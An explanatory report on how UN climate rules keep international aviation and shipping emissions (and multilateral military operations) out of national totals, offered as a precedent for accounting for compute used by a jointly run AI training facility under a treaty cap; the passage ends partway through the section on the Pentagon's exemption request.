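# International aviation and shipping emissions outside national totals, as a precedent for a shared AI compute facility

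## National accounts for emissions and for AI compute

Governments estimate and publish the greenhouse gas emissions from international flights and shipping, but under UN climate rules no country includes them in the national total to which its climate targets apply. This exclusion predates the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set the first binding national targets, and continues under the Paris Agreement of 2015. The fuel sold for these journeys is called bunker fuel.

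AI governance may face a comparable choice. Researchers have drafted treaties that would limit the computing power used to train AI models, and some writers want several states to build and run an AI facility together. A treaty that did both might give the facility an allowance of computing power that didn't count against any state's share. The facility's work could then be recorded much as bunker fuel is, outside national totals. Writers on AI treaties often look to arms control for precedents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) uses the nuclear inspectorate and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) cites the Washington Naval Treaty, which named the ships its parties had to scrap. Climate accounting is a less familiar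 comparison, and it only works if it is possible to keep national accounts of compute.

### How a national inventory works

A national inventory is a state's yearly report of its greenhouse gas emissions under the UN climate convention of 1992, the parent treaty of both Kyoto and Paris. The people who compile it seldom measure gas as it leaves a chimney. For fuel, they take the quantity burned and multiply it by an emission factor:

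emissions (tonnes of CO2) = fuel burned (terajoules) × emission factor (tonnes of CO2 per terajoule)

They do this for power stations, factories, cars and boilers, use other methods for farms and landfills, and add up the results to get the national total. Kyoto's targets applied only to the totals of the Annex I Parties, the industrialised states listed in the convention's first annex.

A national inventory covers emissions on a state's territory, including offshore areas under its jurisdiction. A GHG Management Institute training course for inventory reviewers lists some exceptions, including one for road traffic, whose emissions are counted in the state where the vehicle refuelled. If a lorry driver fills up in Belgium and drives to Spain, Belgium counts all the emissions from that fuel, even though most of it is burned outside Belgium. The guidelines allow this error because it is expected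 to be small. Crossing a border therefore does not by itself prevent a vehicle's emissions from being assigned to a state.

A state reports emissions from international shipping and aviation as a memo item, an entry left out of its national total. It works out how much fuel its suppliers delivered for international journeys, subtracts that amount from the national fuel supply, and calculates the emissions separately. The GHG Management Institute's *Sectoral background data for energy* explains that Table 1.C, the sheet for these items, has entries for bunker fuels and one other category, military and other operations under the UN Charter.

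The label "memo item" can mislead because some emissions reported under it still count toward the national total. Carbon dioxide from burning wood is a memo item in the energy accounts to avoid counting the same carbon twice. The GHG Management Institute directs compilers to record the carbon loss under land use and forestry, where it enters the total. Bunker fuel emissions appear only as a memo item, so the state's total excludes them.

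International transport emissions fall outside the reduction commitments of Annex I Parties because they are absent from national totals, according to the UNFCCC secretariat's page *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport*. If a country's long-haul departures double, its memo item roughly doubles too, but its distance from its target does not change.

According to the UNFCCC's *Emissions resulting from fuel used in international aviation and maritime transportation* (2003), the Annex I Parties that submitted figures for 2000 reported about 202 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent from international aviation and 204 million from international shipping. Together these equalled about 2.4 per cent of national totals. Shipping emissions had stayed roughly flat since 1990, but aviation emissions had grown by 48 per cent, by far the largest rise in any sector.

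### One flight from Paris to New York

Suppose an airliner takes on 50 tonnes of kerosene in Paris and burns it on the way to New York. The fuel contains about 2.2 terajoules of energy, and at roughly 71.5 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, the flight emits about 158 tonnes. The difficulty is deciding which country's total should include these emissions.

For a flight from France to the United States, the territorial rule gives no useful answer because the aircraft burns most of its fuel over the Atlantic, outside any state's territory. France sold the fuel, and the United States received the passengers, many of whom may be neither French nor American. The airline could have its head office in Norway, and a leasing company in Ireland could own the aircraft. Each of these states has some connection to the flight and can fairly argue that another state has a stronger one. Negotiators in the 1990s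 drew up several rules for choosing among them but did not adopt any.

The inventory guidelines classify each leg of a journey as domestic or international by where it starts and ends, regardless of the airline's nationality or the distance. A ship from San Francisco to Honolulu makes a domestic voyage, while a flight from Paris to London is international. If a flight from Paris to New York stops in Lyon to let some passengers off and take others on, the Paris to Lyon leg is domestic and counts in France's total. If it stops in Lyon only to pick up more passengers, the whole journey is international. According to the UNFCCC note of 2003, ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, used a different rule in its own statistics and classed a flight between two cities in one country as international if a foreign airline flew it. Such flights made up a very small share of traffic, but two UN bodies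 could classify the same flight differently.

France therefore reports 158 tonnes for the direct flight in Table 1.C but does not add them to its national total. The United States does the same for the return flight when the aircraft refuels in New York.

### Training compute and two kinds of limit

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip, would take around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At the same rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 160,000 chips about a week, or 40,000 chips about a month.

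*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for limiting compute rather than some other ingredient of AI. The performance of large models improves fairly predictably as developers apply more compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to take back, whereas chips are physical objects. A large cluster uses so much electricity that it can be detected, its owner can keep others from using it, and a handful of firms control key steps in making its chips. Sastry and colleagues add that compute is easy to quantify, which is the property that matters most for accounting.

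Compute is a proxy for what the drafters care about. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting model. Better algorithms also let a developer get more capability from the same number of operations, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 warms the planet about as much as one emitted in 1990. For that reason, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that any treaty threshold would have to fall over the years. Even a perfectly accurate compute account could become a poorer measure of risk each year.

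Most drafts use a per-run threshold, a limit on the compute of any single training run. Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals for international agreements and found that four specify thresholds. Those four would prohibit runs above levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and three of them add a lower level at which licensing or monitoring begins. Domestic regulation also uses thresholds, mostly to trigger scrutiny. Belfield describes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard and saw it as a light burden because in 2025 only a few companies could train at that scale, each once or twice a year.

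A per-run threshold limits the size of each run but sets no total that states could divide among themselves. Under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a country whose companies carry out a hundred runs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each complies fully, although it uses 9 × 10^26 FLOP in all. A country with no runs also complies, but its restraint does not allow any other country to use more.

An aggregate cap limits the compute that all states together may use in a period, say 10^28 FLOP in a year. States can split that amount into national quotas. A country with 40 per cent of the cap could then use 4 × 10^27 FLOP, in one huge run or in many small ones. A larger quota for one state leaves less for the others. Like emissions targets, these quotas require a rule for deciding which state's account each operation belongs to.

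None of the thresholds in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey is a yearly total of this sort. Two of the eight proposals would cap chip production, which would limit the world's supply of compute but would not by itself give any state a share. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) applies tradable allowances to FLOP, but among companies, and its main result is that rational firms would use fewer operations under such a scheme. National quotas for training compute are for now a thought experiment, though a natural one for anyone familiar with climate negotiations.

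### What a shared facility would be

A shared facility is a computing centre that several states fund and govern together under a treaty. Sastry and colleagues list a joint AI "megaproject" among the things governments could do with compute. The nearest working example is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools publicly owned supercomputers across its member states and, since an amendment in 2024, has offered some of that capacity for AI training (*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). No treaty caps Europe's compute, so nobody has had to decide which country's account a EuroHPC training run should count toward.

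States without large clusters have an obvious reason to want such a centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China, which leaves about 3.4 million for everyone else, including unidentified owners. If none of the big owners is based in a country, its government can rent compute only as long as those owners and their governments allow it.

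An aggregate cap would give these states a further reason to pool their compute. If each small country had a quota of 10^25 FLOP, none could train a model that takes 10^26 on its own, even if it had the chips, but ten could do so together. Pooling would also give them a vote on what the centre trains and a claim on the results, which a rental contract would not.

What a treaty would have to grant the facility depends on the kind of limit. Under a per-run threshold, the treaty would grant permission to exceed the threshold, and no other state's position in the accounts would change. Under an aggregate cap, it would have to grant an amount of compute, and someone would have to decide where that amount came from.

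No treaty in force caps training compute or divides it into quotas. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and noted that they depend on metering and verification technology that is not yet good enough. Diplomacy since then has focused on other matters. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Its agenda covers the sharing of testing methods and an alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an understanding that humans should take part in military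 decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no limit on compute. It does mention tighter American controls on the chips that China may buy or rent, but these are unilateral restrictions that China has not accepted as a quota and that do not limit American compute.

### Four questions

Emissions and compute are different enough that a loose comparison could prove almost anything. Four questions keep it honest, and they apply equally to a flight, a ship, a peacekeeping convoy or a training run:

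- Does anyone measure the activity?
- Does any rule limit it?
- Which state answers for it?
- What follows a breach?

Under Kyoto, France measured the emissions from a flight from Paris to Lyon and answered for them. They counted towards the total limited by France's target, and France breached the treaty if that total exceeded the target. France also measures the emissions from a flight from Paris to New York, but no national target covers them and no state answers for them, so they cannot put any state in breach of its target.

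The accountability gap is this combination, in which somebody measures an activity but no state has to answer for limiting it. The gap is narrower than a lack of regulation. ICAO and its maritime counterpart, the IMO, have both tried to impose rules on airlines or shipowners, and such rules may work. They would improve the answer to the second question without changing the answer to the third. The gap can also exist when the data are available, as they are for the New York flight, for which France's figure is public.

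By this definition, AI compute has no accountability gap today. It fails at the first question because no treaty obliges any state to report how much compute its developers use, and the best public figures come from researchers who trace chip sales. A treaty with an aggregate cap would first have to require such reporting. Even then, the fourth question would remain hard. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the point where inspectors detect a violation and leave open what response would follow.

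A shared facility would make the third question especially pressing. Unlike an aircraft over the Atlantic, a computing centre has a fixed location and an electricity bill, so a treaty could count its compute against the host country's quota. The host would object to using up its own quota for the benefit of every other member. Dividing the compute proportionally among the members' quotas would require them to negotiate a formula. The treaty could avoid both arguments by granting the facility a separate compute allowance that counts against no national quota, much as the memo item spared France and the United States an argument over 158 tonnes of carbon dioxide. But the facility's compute might then, like those tonnes, appear in a published table without any state being responsible for limiting it.

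## How Kyoto and Paris left international transport fuel out of national totals

Delegates took up this problem in 1993, while preparing for the climate convention's first conference. They agreed that inventories should cover bunker fuels and asked their secretariat for options for assigning the emissions to particular states. The secretariat responded with a note, *Allocation and Control of Emissions from Bunker Fuels* (Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee for a Framework Convention on Climate Change, 1994), which set out six options.

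Five of the six options would have changed some country's national total. A country could have counted the emissions from all the fuel it sold to international carriers, from the fleets of companies based there, or from the ships and aircraft on its register. Or it could have counted the emissions from transporting passengers and cargo bound for that country, or from transporting those that had set out from it. The remaining option also counted emissions by fuel sales but recorded them in a separate account.

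The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, had already told inventory compilers to list bunker emissions separately until governments agreed on how to allocate them. In January 1994, the secretariat wrote that governments might have only "limited incentives" to cut these emissions because the emissions would be separate from national commitments.

The same note shows why some governments would want the separate account anyway. Counting bunker fuel sales would raise estimated CO2 emissions only slightly for many countries, but by more than 50 per cent for some small countries with major harbours and airports.

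Statisticians at the time disagreed about whether this fuel belonged in national accounts. The UN's energy statistics kept both international aviation and marine fuel separate, but the International Energy Agency and the EU's statistical office separated only marine fuel and counted international aviation fuel as national consumption. So excluding aviation fuel, at least, was a choice. The secretariat suggested that delegates with more pressing business could accept the IPCC's instructions provisionally, "without prejudice to any future decision on allocation". More than thirty years later, states still report under much the same instructions.

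### The eight options of 1996

The first conference, held in Berlin in 1995, passed the question to the convention's technical committee, the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA). The secretariat wrote the SBSTA a longer options paper, UNFCCC (1996), which examined each of eight options first for aircraft and then for ships.

The paper first considered leaving the emissions unallocated, which was already the practice. This needs no data beyond what states already report, though many struggled to separate domestic from international fuel. No state's total rises, so states with hubs and large ports gain most. Carriers have nothing to evade, because their emissions don't count toward any state's total. The secretariat added that someone would still have to take final responsibility for controlling the emissions, and that ICAO and the IMO could not do so because neither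 is a Party to the convention.

Proportional allocation would give each state a share of the world's bunker emissions equal to its share of all national emissions:

addition to a state's total = world bunker emissions × (the state's national emissions ÷ all states' national emissions)

The secretariat estimated that international aviation burned 138 million tonnes of fuel a year. At 3.155 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of fuel, that comes to 435 million tonnes of CO2, or 1.7 per cent of the roughly 26,000 million tonnes emitted from all sources in 1990. The secretariat rounded this to 2 per cent, so a state that emitted 500 million tonnes at home would add about 10 million for aviation. Shipping also came to about 2 per cent, so the state would add another 10 million and report 520 million in all.

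The aviation figure was probably too high. In comments published in the UNFCCC's *International Transportation* (1999), ICAO explained that its estimate of 138 million tonnes covered all civil aviation, including domestic flights. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options* later put the international share at 1.3 per cent, which would reduce the example state's aviation addition from 10 million tonnes to 6.5 million. Under this option, such an error changes every state's account by the same percentage, so no state gains an advantage.

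Later data show how the rule would have affected particular countries. In 2002, emissions from international shipping fuel sold in the Netherlands equalled almost 27 per cent of the Dutch national total, according to the UNFCCC's *Information on greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and maritime transport* (2005). Proportional allocation would have reduced that to about 2 per cent. Landlocked Slovakia, whose emissions from aviation and shipping bunker fuel together equalled less than 0.2 per cent of its national total, would have had to add about 4 per cent. The Danish agency noted that France, Sweden and other countries with ample nuclear or hydroelectric power would also be assigned relatively few emissions, however much their citizens flew.

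A carrier could not evade the proportional rule by refuelling abroad or changing its flag, because neither affects any state's share. But the rule gives a state almost no reason to cut international transport emissions. Suppose a state with 2 per cent of the world's national emissions persuades airlines to cut emissions from flights leaving its airports by a million tonnes. Its account falls by 20,000 tonnes, and other states' accounts fall by a total of 980,000. Norway made this objection, without the arithmetic, in its 1999 submission to the UNFCCC.

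Allocation by place of fuel sale had the best data, since governments already collected sales figures. It also had a precedent in road transport, where the state that sells the fuel counts the emissions. But it would add to the totals of port and hub states, which could do little to reduce these emissions. A state has few ways to make a foreign ship more efficient, and a fuel tax would encourage the ship to refuel elsewhere.

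Ships can easily refuel wherever fuel is cheap along their route. The UNFCCC paper of 1996 noted that fuel could make up more than half of a ship's operating costs. Singapore, which had not yet joined the convention, sold about a tenth of the world's marine fuel oil. Aircraft have less freedom because the weight of extra fuel makes them burn more. On short routes, though, an airliner can load enough for several stops, a practice called tankering.

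The fourth option would have assigned emissions to countries by the nationality of the transport company, the country of registration or the country of the operator. Airlines usually knew how much fuel they had loaded worldwide. Ships already logged their fuel deliveries under MARPOL, the IMO's convention on pollution from ships, although governments would have had to improve how they collected the records. For shipping, the choice among these three criteria would have shifted large amounts of emissions between countries. The table uses figures from the UNFCCC paper to show countries' shares of the world cargo fleet by carrying capacity and of the marine fuel oil sold for international voyages. A dash means that the secretariat did not list the country among the leaders.

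| Country | Fleet by registration, 1995 (%) | Fleet by ownership, 1992 (%) | Fuel oil sales, 1993 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 15.0 | – | – |
| Liberia | 13.5 | – | – |
| Greece | 7.2 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
| Norway | 4.2 | 7.9 | – |
| Japan | 3.9 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Singapore | 2.9 | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| United States | 2.3 | 8.7 | 21.0 |
| Netherlands | – | – | 12.3 |

A registration rule would have made Panama and Liberia responsible for the emissions of more than a quarter of the fleet, although they had little control over how the ships operated. The United States' share would have been 2 per cent by registration and 21 per cent by fuel oil sales. An ownership rule would have assigned Greece and Norway emissions from ships that rarely visited those countries.

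An owner can change a ship's registration quickly and cheaply, so the registration rule is the easiest to evade. Company nationality is harder to change but harder to establish, since one ship may have an owner, a manager and a charterer in three countries. Norway told the SBSTA that it could not reliably estimate its fleet's fuel use because most of the ships flew foreign flags. The approach's one real advantage, strongest for airlines, was that a company's home state can set standards for the whole fleet, wherever it operates.

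A route rule would assign the emissions to the country where the aircraft or ship departs, to the country where it arrives, or half to each. With an equal split, France and the United States would each count 79 of the 158 tonnes from the Paris to New York flight. Over a return trip, each country's total would be about the same under all three versions. The rule needs movement records and a model of fuel use for each type of aircraft or ship. The secretariat thought this feasible for long journeys and much harder for ships that make many short stops. Countries with hubs would again have to count emissions from transit passengers. Tankering would not affect the totals, because the rule ignores where the carrier bought the fuel. A shipowner could still add a stop at a port just outside the scheme, so that only the last short leg counted.

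The next option on the list was to allocate emissions by the destination of the passengers or cargo. A state would count the share of each journey's fuel used to carry people or goods bound for it, or would split that share with the state they left. When the secretariat wrote, nobody had a system for collecting such data or a method for converting it into emissions. If a passenger jet carried freight in its hold, for example, someone would have to decide how much of the fuel to assign to each. The destination can also be hard to establish. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee noted in 1994 that sea cargo bound for a landlocked country always lands in another country first. A trader could exploit this by declaring the transit port as the destination.

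The seventh option would assign emissions to the country of origin of the passenger or the country of the cargo's owner. A German tourist's share of the emissions from the flight from Paris to New York would count in Germany. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency judged this probably the closest of the eight options to the principle that the polluter pays. It would favour developing countries, because much of the fuel sold there carries travellers from rich ones, and hubs would not have to count emissions from transit traffic. It also had the most demanding data requirements of the eight, because airlines seldom published their passengers' nationalities and cargo can change hands at sea. An owner could also shift the emissions to another country by selling the cargo to an affiliate there.

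The last option, national space, would have had each state count whatever ships and aircraft emitted in its waters and airspace, as inventories do for most other emissions. It would require matching fuel use to the path of each journey, and states beneath busy air corridors would have to count emissions from aircraft that never landed there. Airlines could also avoid a strict country by flying around it. The secretariat rejected the option as unfeasible because ships and aircraft burn much of their fuel on or over the high seas, and no state would count those emissions.

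In December 1996 the SBSTA kept five of the eight options as the basis for further work: no allocation, place of fuel sale, operator or registry, route, and destination of passengers or cargo. The UNFCCC report on the session gives no reason for the selection, which is odd because the SBSTA dropped proportional allocation, for which the data already existed, and kept the route and passenger rules, which the secretariat had marked as less practical. It also attached a condition to no allocation, asking states to consider recognising "the responsibilities of the international community", wording that assigns responsibility but names no state.

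### What Kyoto required

A year later, at Kyoto, negotiators had to decide how the new national targets would treat this fuel. The EU and New Zealand had proposed provisions on both aviation and shipping, and Switzerland had proposed one on aviation. The EU and Swiss proposals raised the possibility of taxing the fuel. A paragraph on the subject disappeared from one conference draft and returned in a later one as part of a compromise. It was no longer in an optional list of policies and now used the word "shall", but it no longer mentioned taxation. In exchange, Switzerland obtained a sentence in a separate decision that kept the allocation question open.

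The paragraph became Article 2.2 of the Protocol, which binds "the Parties included in Annex I". *Climate Change and Reduction of Emissions of Greenhouse Gases from Ships* (Karim and Alam, 2010) points out that the obligation therefore falls only on certain developed countries. Panama, Singapore and China had no duty under it, and neither did the United States, which signed the Protocol but never ratified it. ICAO and the IMO were not Parties, so they could not breach the article.

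These states "shall pursue limitation or reduction" of the emissions. "Shall" creates a legal duty, but "pursue" makes it only a duty to try. A government that proposed strong measures at the IMO and lost every vote could reasonably say that it had complied. "Limitation" is weaker than "reduction", since a state can limit emissions by letting them grow more slowly than they otherwise would. The duty covers gases not controlled by the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, that come from "aviation and marine bunker fuels", which leaves domestic flights and voyages under the national targets.

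The Annex I Parties had to do this "working through" ICAO for aviation and the IMO for shipping. Most members of these organisations had no such duty, so a developed country could propose a measure there but needed the agreement of governments that Kyoto had exempted. The article does not specify whether a state may also act outside the two agencies, which became important when the EU later did so.

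The Protocol sets no amount or date for cutting bunker fuel emissions, most likely because of how its other targets worked. Kyoto's main targets added up to a cut of 5.2 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012, and each Annex I Party had its own percentage, measured against its own national total. A percentage for bunker fuel would have needed a baseline assigned to particular Parties, and after three years of work there was no agreement on how to assign it. A joint target for all Annex I Parties would still have required negotiators to decide which of the world's voyages counted as theirs. A target for the whole sector would have covered developing countries, which had refused targets of any kind.

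The consequences of failure differed too. Under rules that governments agreed after Kyoto, an Annex I Party that exceeded its national target lost 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess. For Article 2.2, the duty that a reviewer could check was reporting. The UNFCCC note of 2005 explains that states that ratified the Protocol had to describe in their national communications what they were doing to implement the article.

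The accounting rule is in paragraph 4 of the UNFCCC's *Decision 2/CP.3*, which governments adopted on 11 December 1997 alongside the Kyoto Protocol. There the conference only "recalls" that, under the IPCC's guidelines, emissions from fuel sold for international transport "should not be included in national totals, but reported separately". The next paragraph, on multilateral operations under the UN Charter, uses the stronger language of "decides" and "shall". The guidelines still had legal weight, because the Protocol required states to use the IPCC's methods for the first round of targets.

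Paragraph 4 "urges" the SBSTA to elaborate further on including these emissions in Parties' "overall greenhouse gas inventories". This sentence came from Switzerland. An inventory contains both the national total and the memo items, so governments soon read "inclusion" in two ways, as counting the emissions toward targets or as merely reporting them better.

### Attempts to reopen allocation

The disagreement was already public by 1999, when the SBSTA received seven submissions from Parties. In the UNFCCC's collection of these submissions, the United States wrote that the Parties had "settled this issue" at Kyoto by deciding not to allocate the emissions to national totals. It read paragraph 4 as a call for more accurate separate reporting. The EU read it as a mandate to keep working on allocation and wanted a solution before 2005, in time for negotiations on a second round of targets. Switzerland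 hoped for a decision within about a year. Norway wanted the emissions included in national commitments and preferred to split them between the countries of departure and arrival.

New Zealand called allocation premature, and Japan warned against prejudging the work of ICAO and the IMO. Australia and the United States thought that states should first agree on a policy and then choose an accounting rule to suit it. Both governments objected even to a consultant's comparison of the eight options. Australia asked for the discussion of the options' merits to be removed, and the United States wanted the whole chapter deleted.

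It was reasonable to argue that the policy should come before the accounting rule, because the choice of rule depends partly on the policy. A fuel tax works best with sales data, and a standard for airlines works best with company data. But waiting for a policy also removed the pressure to produce one. The EU recognised this and said it might accept leaving the emissions unallocated if ICAO and the IMO made "demonstrable progress". It also warned that setting up data systems for the more complicated rules could take three to five years, so a delay until 2005 would have been hard to make up.

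The EU was less united than its submission suggests. In December 2002 the Danish presidency asked member states and the European Commission which option they preferred, and the Danish Environmental Protection Agency reported the answers. Of the six member states that replied, only Austria and Spain ranked any options. Spain's first choice was to allocate emissions by the nationality of the airline. Austria's was to assign emissions to companies and cap them directly, with no allocation to countries. The Commission's first choice was to allocate aircraft emissions by fuel sales and ship emissions by route.

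The Danish agency found that, for aviation, the fuel-sale, route and passenger-destination rules gave most countries similar amounts. All three would also assign more than a third of the emissions to developing countries, which had no targets. The airline rule would assign more to rich countries. So the states that wanted allocation could probably have compromised on their disagreements over data, but their disagreement with states that wanted no allocation at all was harder to resolve.

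The EU's deadline passed without a decision. The UNFCCC's *Chronological development under the SBSTA* records that Parties could not agree on substantive conclusions in May 2005 and did not finish their discussion that winter. At each session in 2006 and 2007, they agreed to continue at the next one. In June 2008 they decided to hear reports from ICAO and the IMO and to return to the substantive discussion in 2010. In 2010 they noted the reports, as they did at nineteen sessions in a row from December 2008 to November 2017.

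Meanwhile, a second dispute had developed over whether the same rules should apply to all countries. The climate convention rests on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which developed countries must do more, but ICAO and the IMO have traditionally applied the same rules to every airline and every ship. Transport & Environment's *Bunker fuels and the Kyoto Protocol* (2009), a campaign group's history of the talks, describes both agencies as deadlocked on this point. Developed countries wanted global measures so that their carriers would not lose business, while influential developing countries insisted that developed countries had the duty to act. Article 2.2 had contained both ideas from the start, since it placed the duty on Annex I Parties but directed them to work through these two agencies.

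Before the Copenhagen conference of 2009, the EU proposed that the new agreement set targets for the sectors themselves, 10 per cent below 2005 levels by 2020 for aviation and 20 per cent for shipping, and leave the measures to ICAO and the IMO. That would have avoided allocating the emissions to states. The Copenhagen accord did not mention either sector. As the negotiating group on long-term action prepared to close, the EU was asking for much less. The Third World Network reported that the EU supported a proposal from Singapore and wanted some words on paper to get the work moving. Earlier in the same discussion, India had said that the two agencies' work should respect the convention's principles. The second round of Kyoto targets, which governments adopted at Doha in 2012, still excluded international transport fuel.

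### Paris and the meaning of "economy-wide"

The Paris Agreement gave negotiators another chance to address aviation and shipping, because it dropped Kyoto's division between states with targets and states without. Each Party now writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution. The text that governments compiled in February 2015 included an option calling for global emission targets for the two sectors. A weaker clause, which would have required all Parties, not only developed ones, to pursue limits through ICAO and the IMO, survived into the Paris conference that December. The French presidency left the clause out of the draft it released on 9 December, and the agreement adopted three days later does not mention either sector. During the same conference, the SBSTA again noted the two agencies' reports.

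In 2018, at Katowice, governments adopted detailed rules for inventories under the Paris Agreement and kept the earlier reporting rule for international transport fuel. Each Party again "should" report emissions from international aviation and marine bunker fuel as two separate entries and leave them out of its national total. The main change is that one set of instructions now covers both developed and developing countries, with some flexibility for developing countries that need it.

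Whether a pledge must cover emissions from international aviation and shipping depends on Article 4.4 of the Paris Agreement, which says developed countries "should continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets". Those who want the fuel counted argue that airlines and shipping are part of the economy by any ordinary definition. They also point out that the agreement's temperature goal covers all human emissions, as does its aim of balancing emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and that Paris has no equivalent of the Kyoto clause that left bunker fuel to other bodies.

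The opposing case relies on what states have done. They measure progress against most pledges with their inventories, whose totals exclude emissions from international transport fuel. Negotiators removed a draft clause on aviation and shipping, which suggests that they meant to keep the existing arrangement. Most governments have written their pledges on that basis, and a court interpreting a treaty gives weight to how its parties apply it.

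No text settles the dispute. "Economy-wide" has no definition, and even a clear one would be hard to enforce because Article 4.4 uses the word "should". A state can still include the fuel in its pledge, because the reporting rule governs the inventory total and a pledge can add to it. The 2018 accounting guidance asks Parties to strive to include all categories of emissions in their pledges and requires them to explain any they exclude, so a government that leaves out its international flights must explain why, even if it has no obligation to reduce those emissions.

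The SBSTA has not resolved the matter. According to the UNFCCC chronology, its members could not agree on any conclusions about bunker fuel at Katowice or at either session in 2019, so the item moved automatically to the next agenda. They deferred it in 2021 and agreed in 2022 to continue considering it.

### Two advisory opinions

With the negotiations stalled, a commission of small island states asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires governments to do about climate change. On 21 May 2024, the tribunal unanimously answered that greenhouse gas emissions are a form of marine pollution, so states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control them. The standard of care is stringent and depends partly on each state's means.

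The tribunal's opinion held that complying with the Paris Agreement is not enough to meet a state's duties under the law of the sea, so the omission of bunker fuel from the Paris text is not a complete defence. The tribunal also applied the convention's articles on pollution from vessels and through the atmosphere, which require a state to adopt laws for ships that fly its flag and aircraft on its register, and to work on common rules through the competent international organisations. In effect, this places the duty on the state of registry, one of the candidates from 1996. For shipping, it therefore falls on Panama and Liberia before the Netherlands or the United States. The duty is only to regulate with due care, and the tribunal did not set a quantity or tell any state to add the emissions to its national total.

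The International Court of Justice went further on responsibility in its opinion of 23 July 2025, which the UN General Assembly had requested at Vanuatu's urging. The court found, also unanimously, that a state has limited freedom in writing its pledge, which must reflect its highest possible ambition. Customary law separately obliges every state, including those outside the climate treaties, to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state can breach that duty by failing to regulate private companies, and may then have to stop the conduct and pay compensation for any damage that someone proves the breach caused.

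Under that reasoning, airlines and shipowners are not exempt merely because their emissions appear in a memo item. But the court did not choose among the allocation options or rule that pledges must include bunker fuel. It said that full compliance with the climate treaties in good faith suggests substantial compliance with customary law but does not guarantee it. A state could cite that passage to defend the existing accounts, and a claimant could reply that customary law covers emissions that the accounts leave out. Advisory opinions do not bind states, so only a contested case could settle the point.

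The two courts nevertheless changed the kind of question a government may face. France can breach its duty of due diligence by failing to regulate departures from Paris, the United States by failing to regulate arrivals in New York, and Norway by failing to regulate its airline, all over the same flight. An inventory, however, has to divide that flight's 158 tonnes into shares that total 158, and governments have still not agreed how.

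## Emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter

The Kyoto decision that kept bunker fuel outside national totals also has a rule for operations that several states carry out together, such as peacekeeping missions. Governments approve these missions jointly, so they are a closer precedent for a shared facility than commercial flights are.

Under paragraph 5 of the UNFCCC's Decision 2/CP.3 (1997), states leave emissions from "multilateral operations pursuant to the Charter of the United Nations" out of national totals and report them separately. "Other emissions related to operations" must go into the totals of "one or more Parties involved". For example, if Ireland and India send trucks to a UN peacekeeping force, neither adds the trucks' emissions to its total. If American and German troops train together in Bavaria with no UN mandate, the emissions must go into the American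 total, the German total, or both.

The wording on other emissions refers only to "operations", without "joint" or "multilateral", so read literally it might also apply to a state acting alone. But American officials took it to concern joint operations. *Climate Change* (Wickwire 1997), a cable the State Department sent to all its embassies eight days after the conference, explained that states could decide among themselves how to account for such operations, and gave American training in Germany as the example.

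The decision does not define which operations are "pursuant to" the Charter. The Charter lets states use force with the Security Council's authorisation or in individual or collective self-defence, and governments often claim self-defence for operations that others call illegal. The decision does not appoint anyone to certify which operations qualify, so in practice each state classifies its own.

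### The Pentagon's request

The rule began with a request from the US Department of Defense. According to *Climate Treaty*, an internal note of 23 November 1997, the Pentagon first wanted the treaty to exempt all military operations and training, but no other agency or White House office agreed. The Pentagon then asked for an exemption for military bunker fuel, the right to count American bases overseas in the American total, an exemption for multilateral operations, and support for sparing operations and training in any domestic scheme. Its wording on multilateral operations covered collective self-defence, peacekeeping, peace enforcement and humanitarian aid, and did not require a UN mandate. The Pentagon thought this would include all training overseas.

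The State Department resisted raising the exemption at Kyoto. Its staff suggested that, if the United States had to ask for it, it should seek a conference decision or a statement by the chair. Either would attract less attention than an article in the Protocol and could wait until late in the meeting. A week later, Sperling, McGinty and colleagues (1997) reported in *Kyoto*, a memo to President Clinton, that a decision would satisfy the Pentagon, but that without one the Pentagon wanted the United States to stay out of the agreement. American negotiators pushed the exemption through in the final hours, according to IPS News.

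American diplomats presented the request to other governments as a matter of peacekeeping. In October, they gave the Russian delegation the U.S. State Department's *Statement of the United States of America Regarding a National Security or National Emergency Provision* (1997), which warned that emission limits could prevent rapid decisions about training and using multilateral forces. It also said that the emissions of forces abroad are relatively difficult to calculate.

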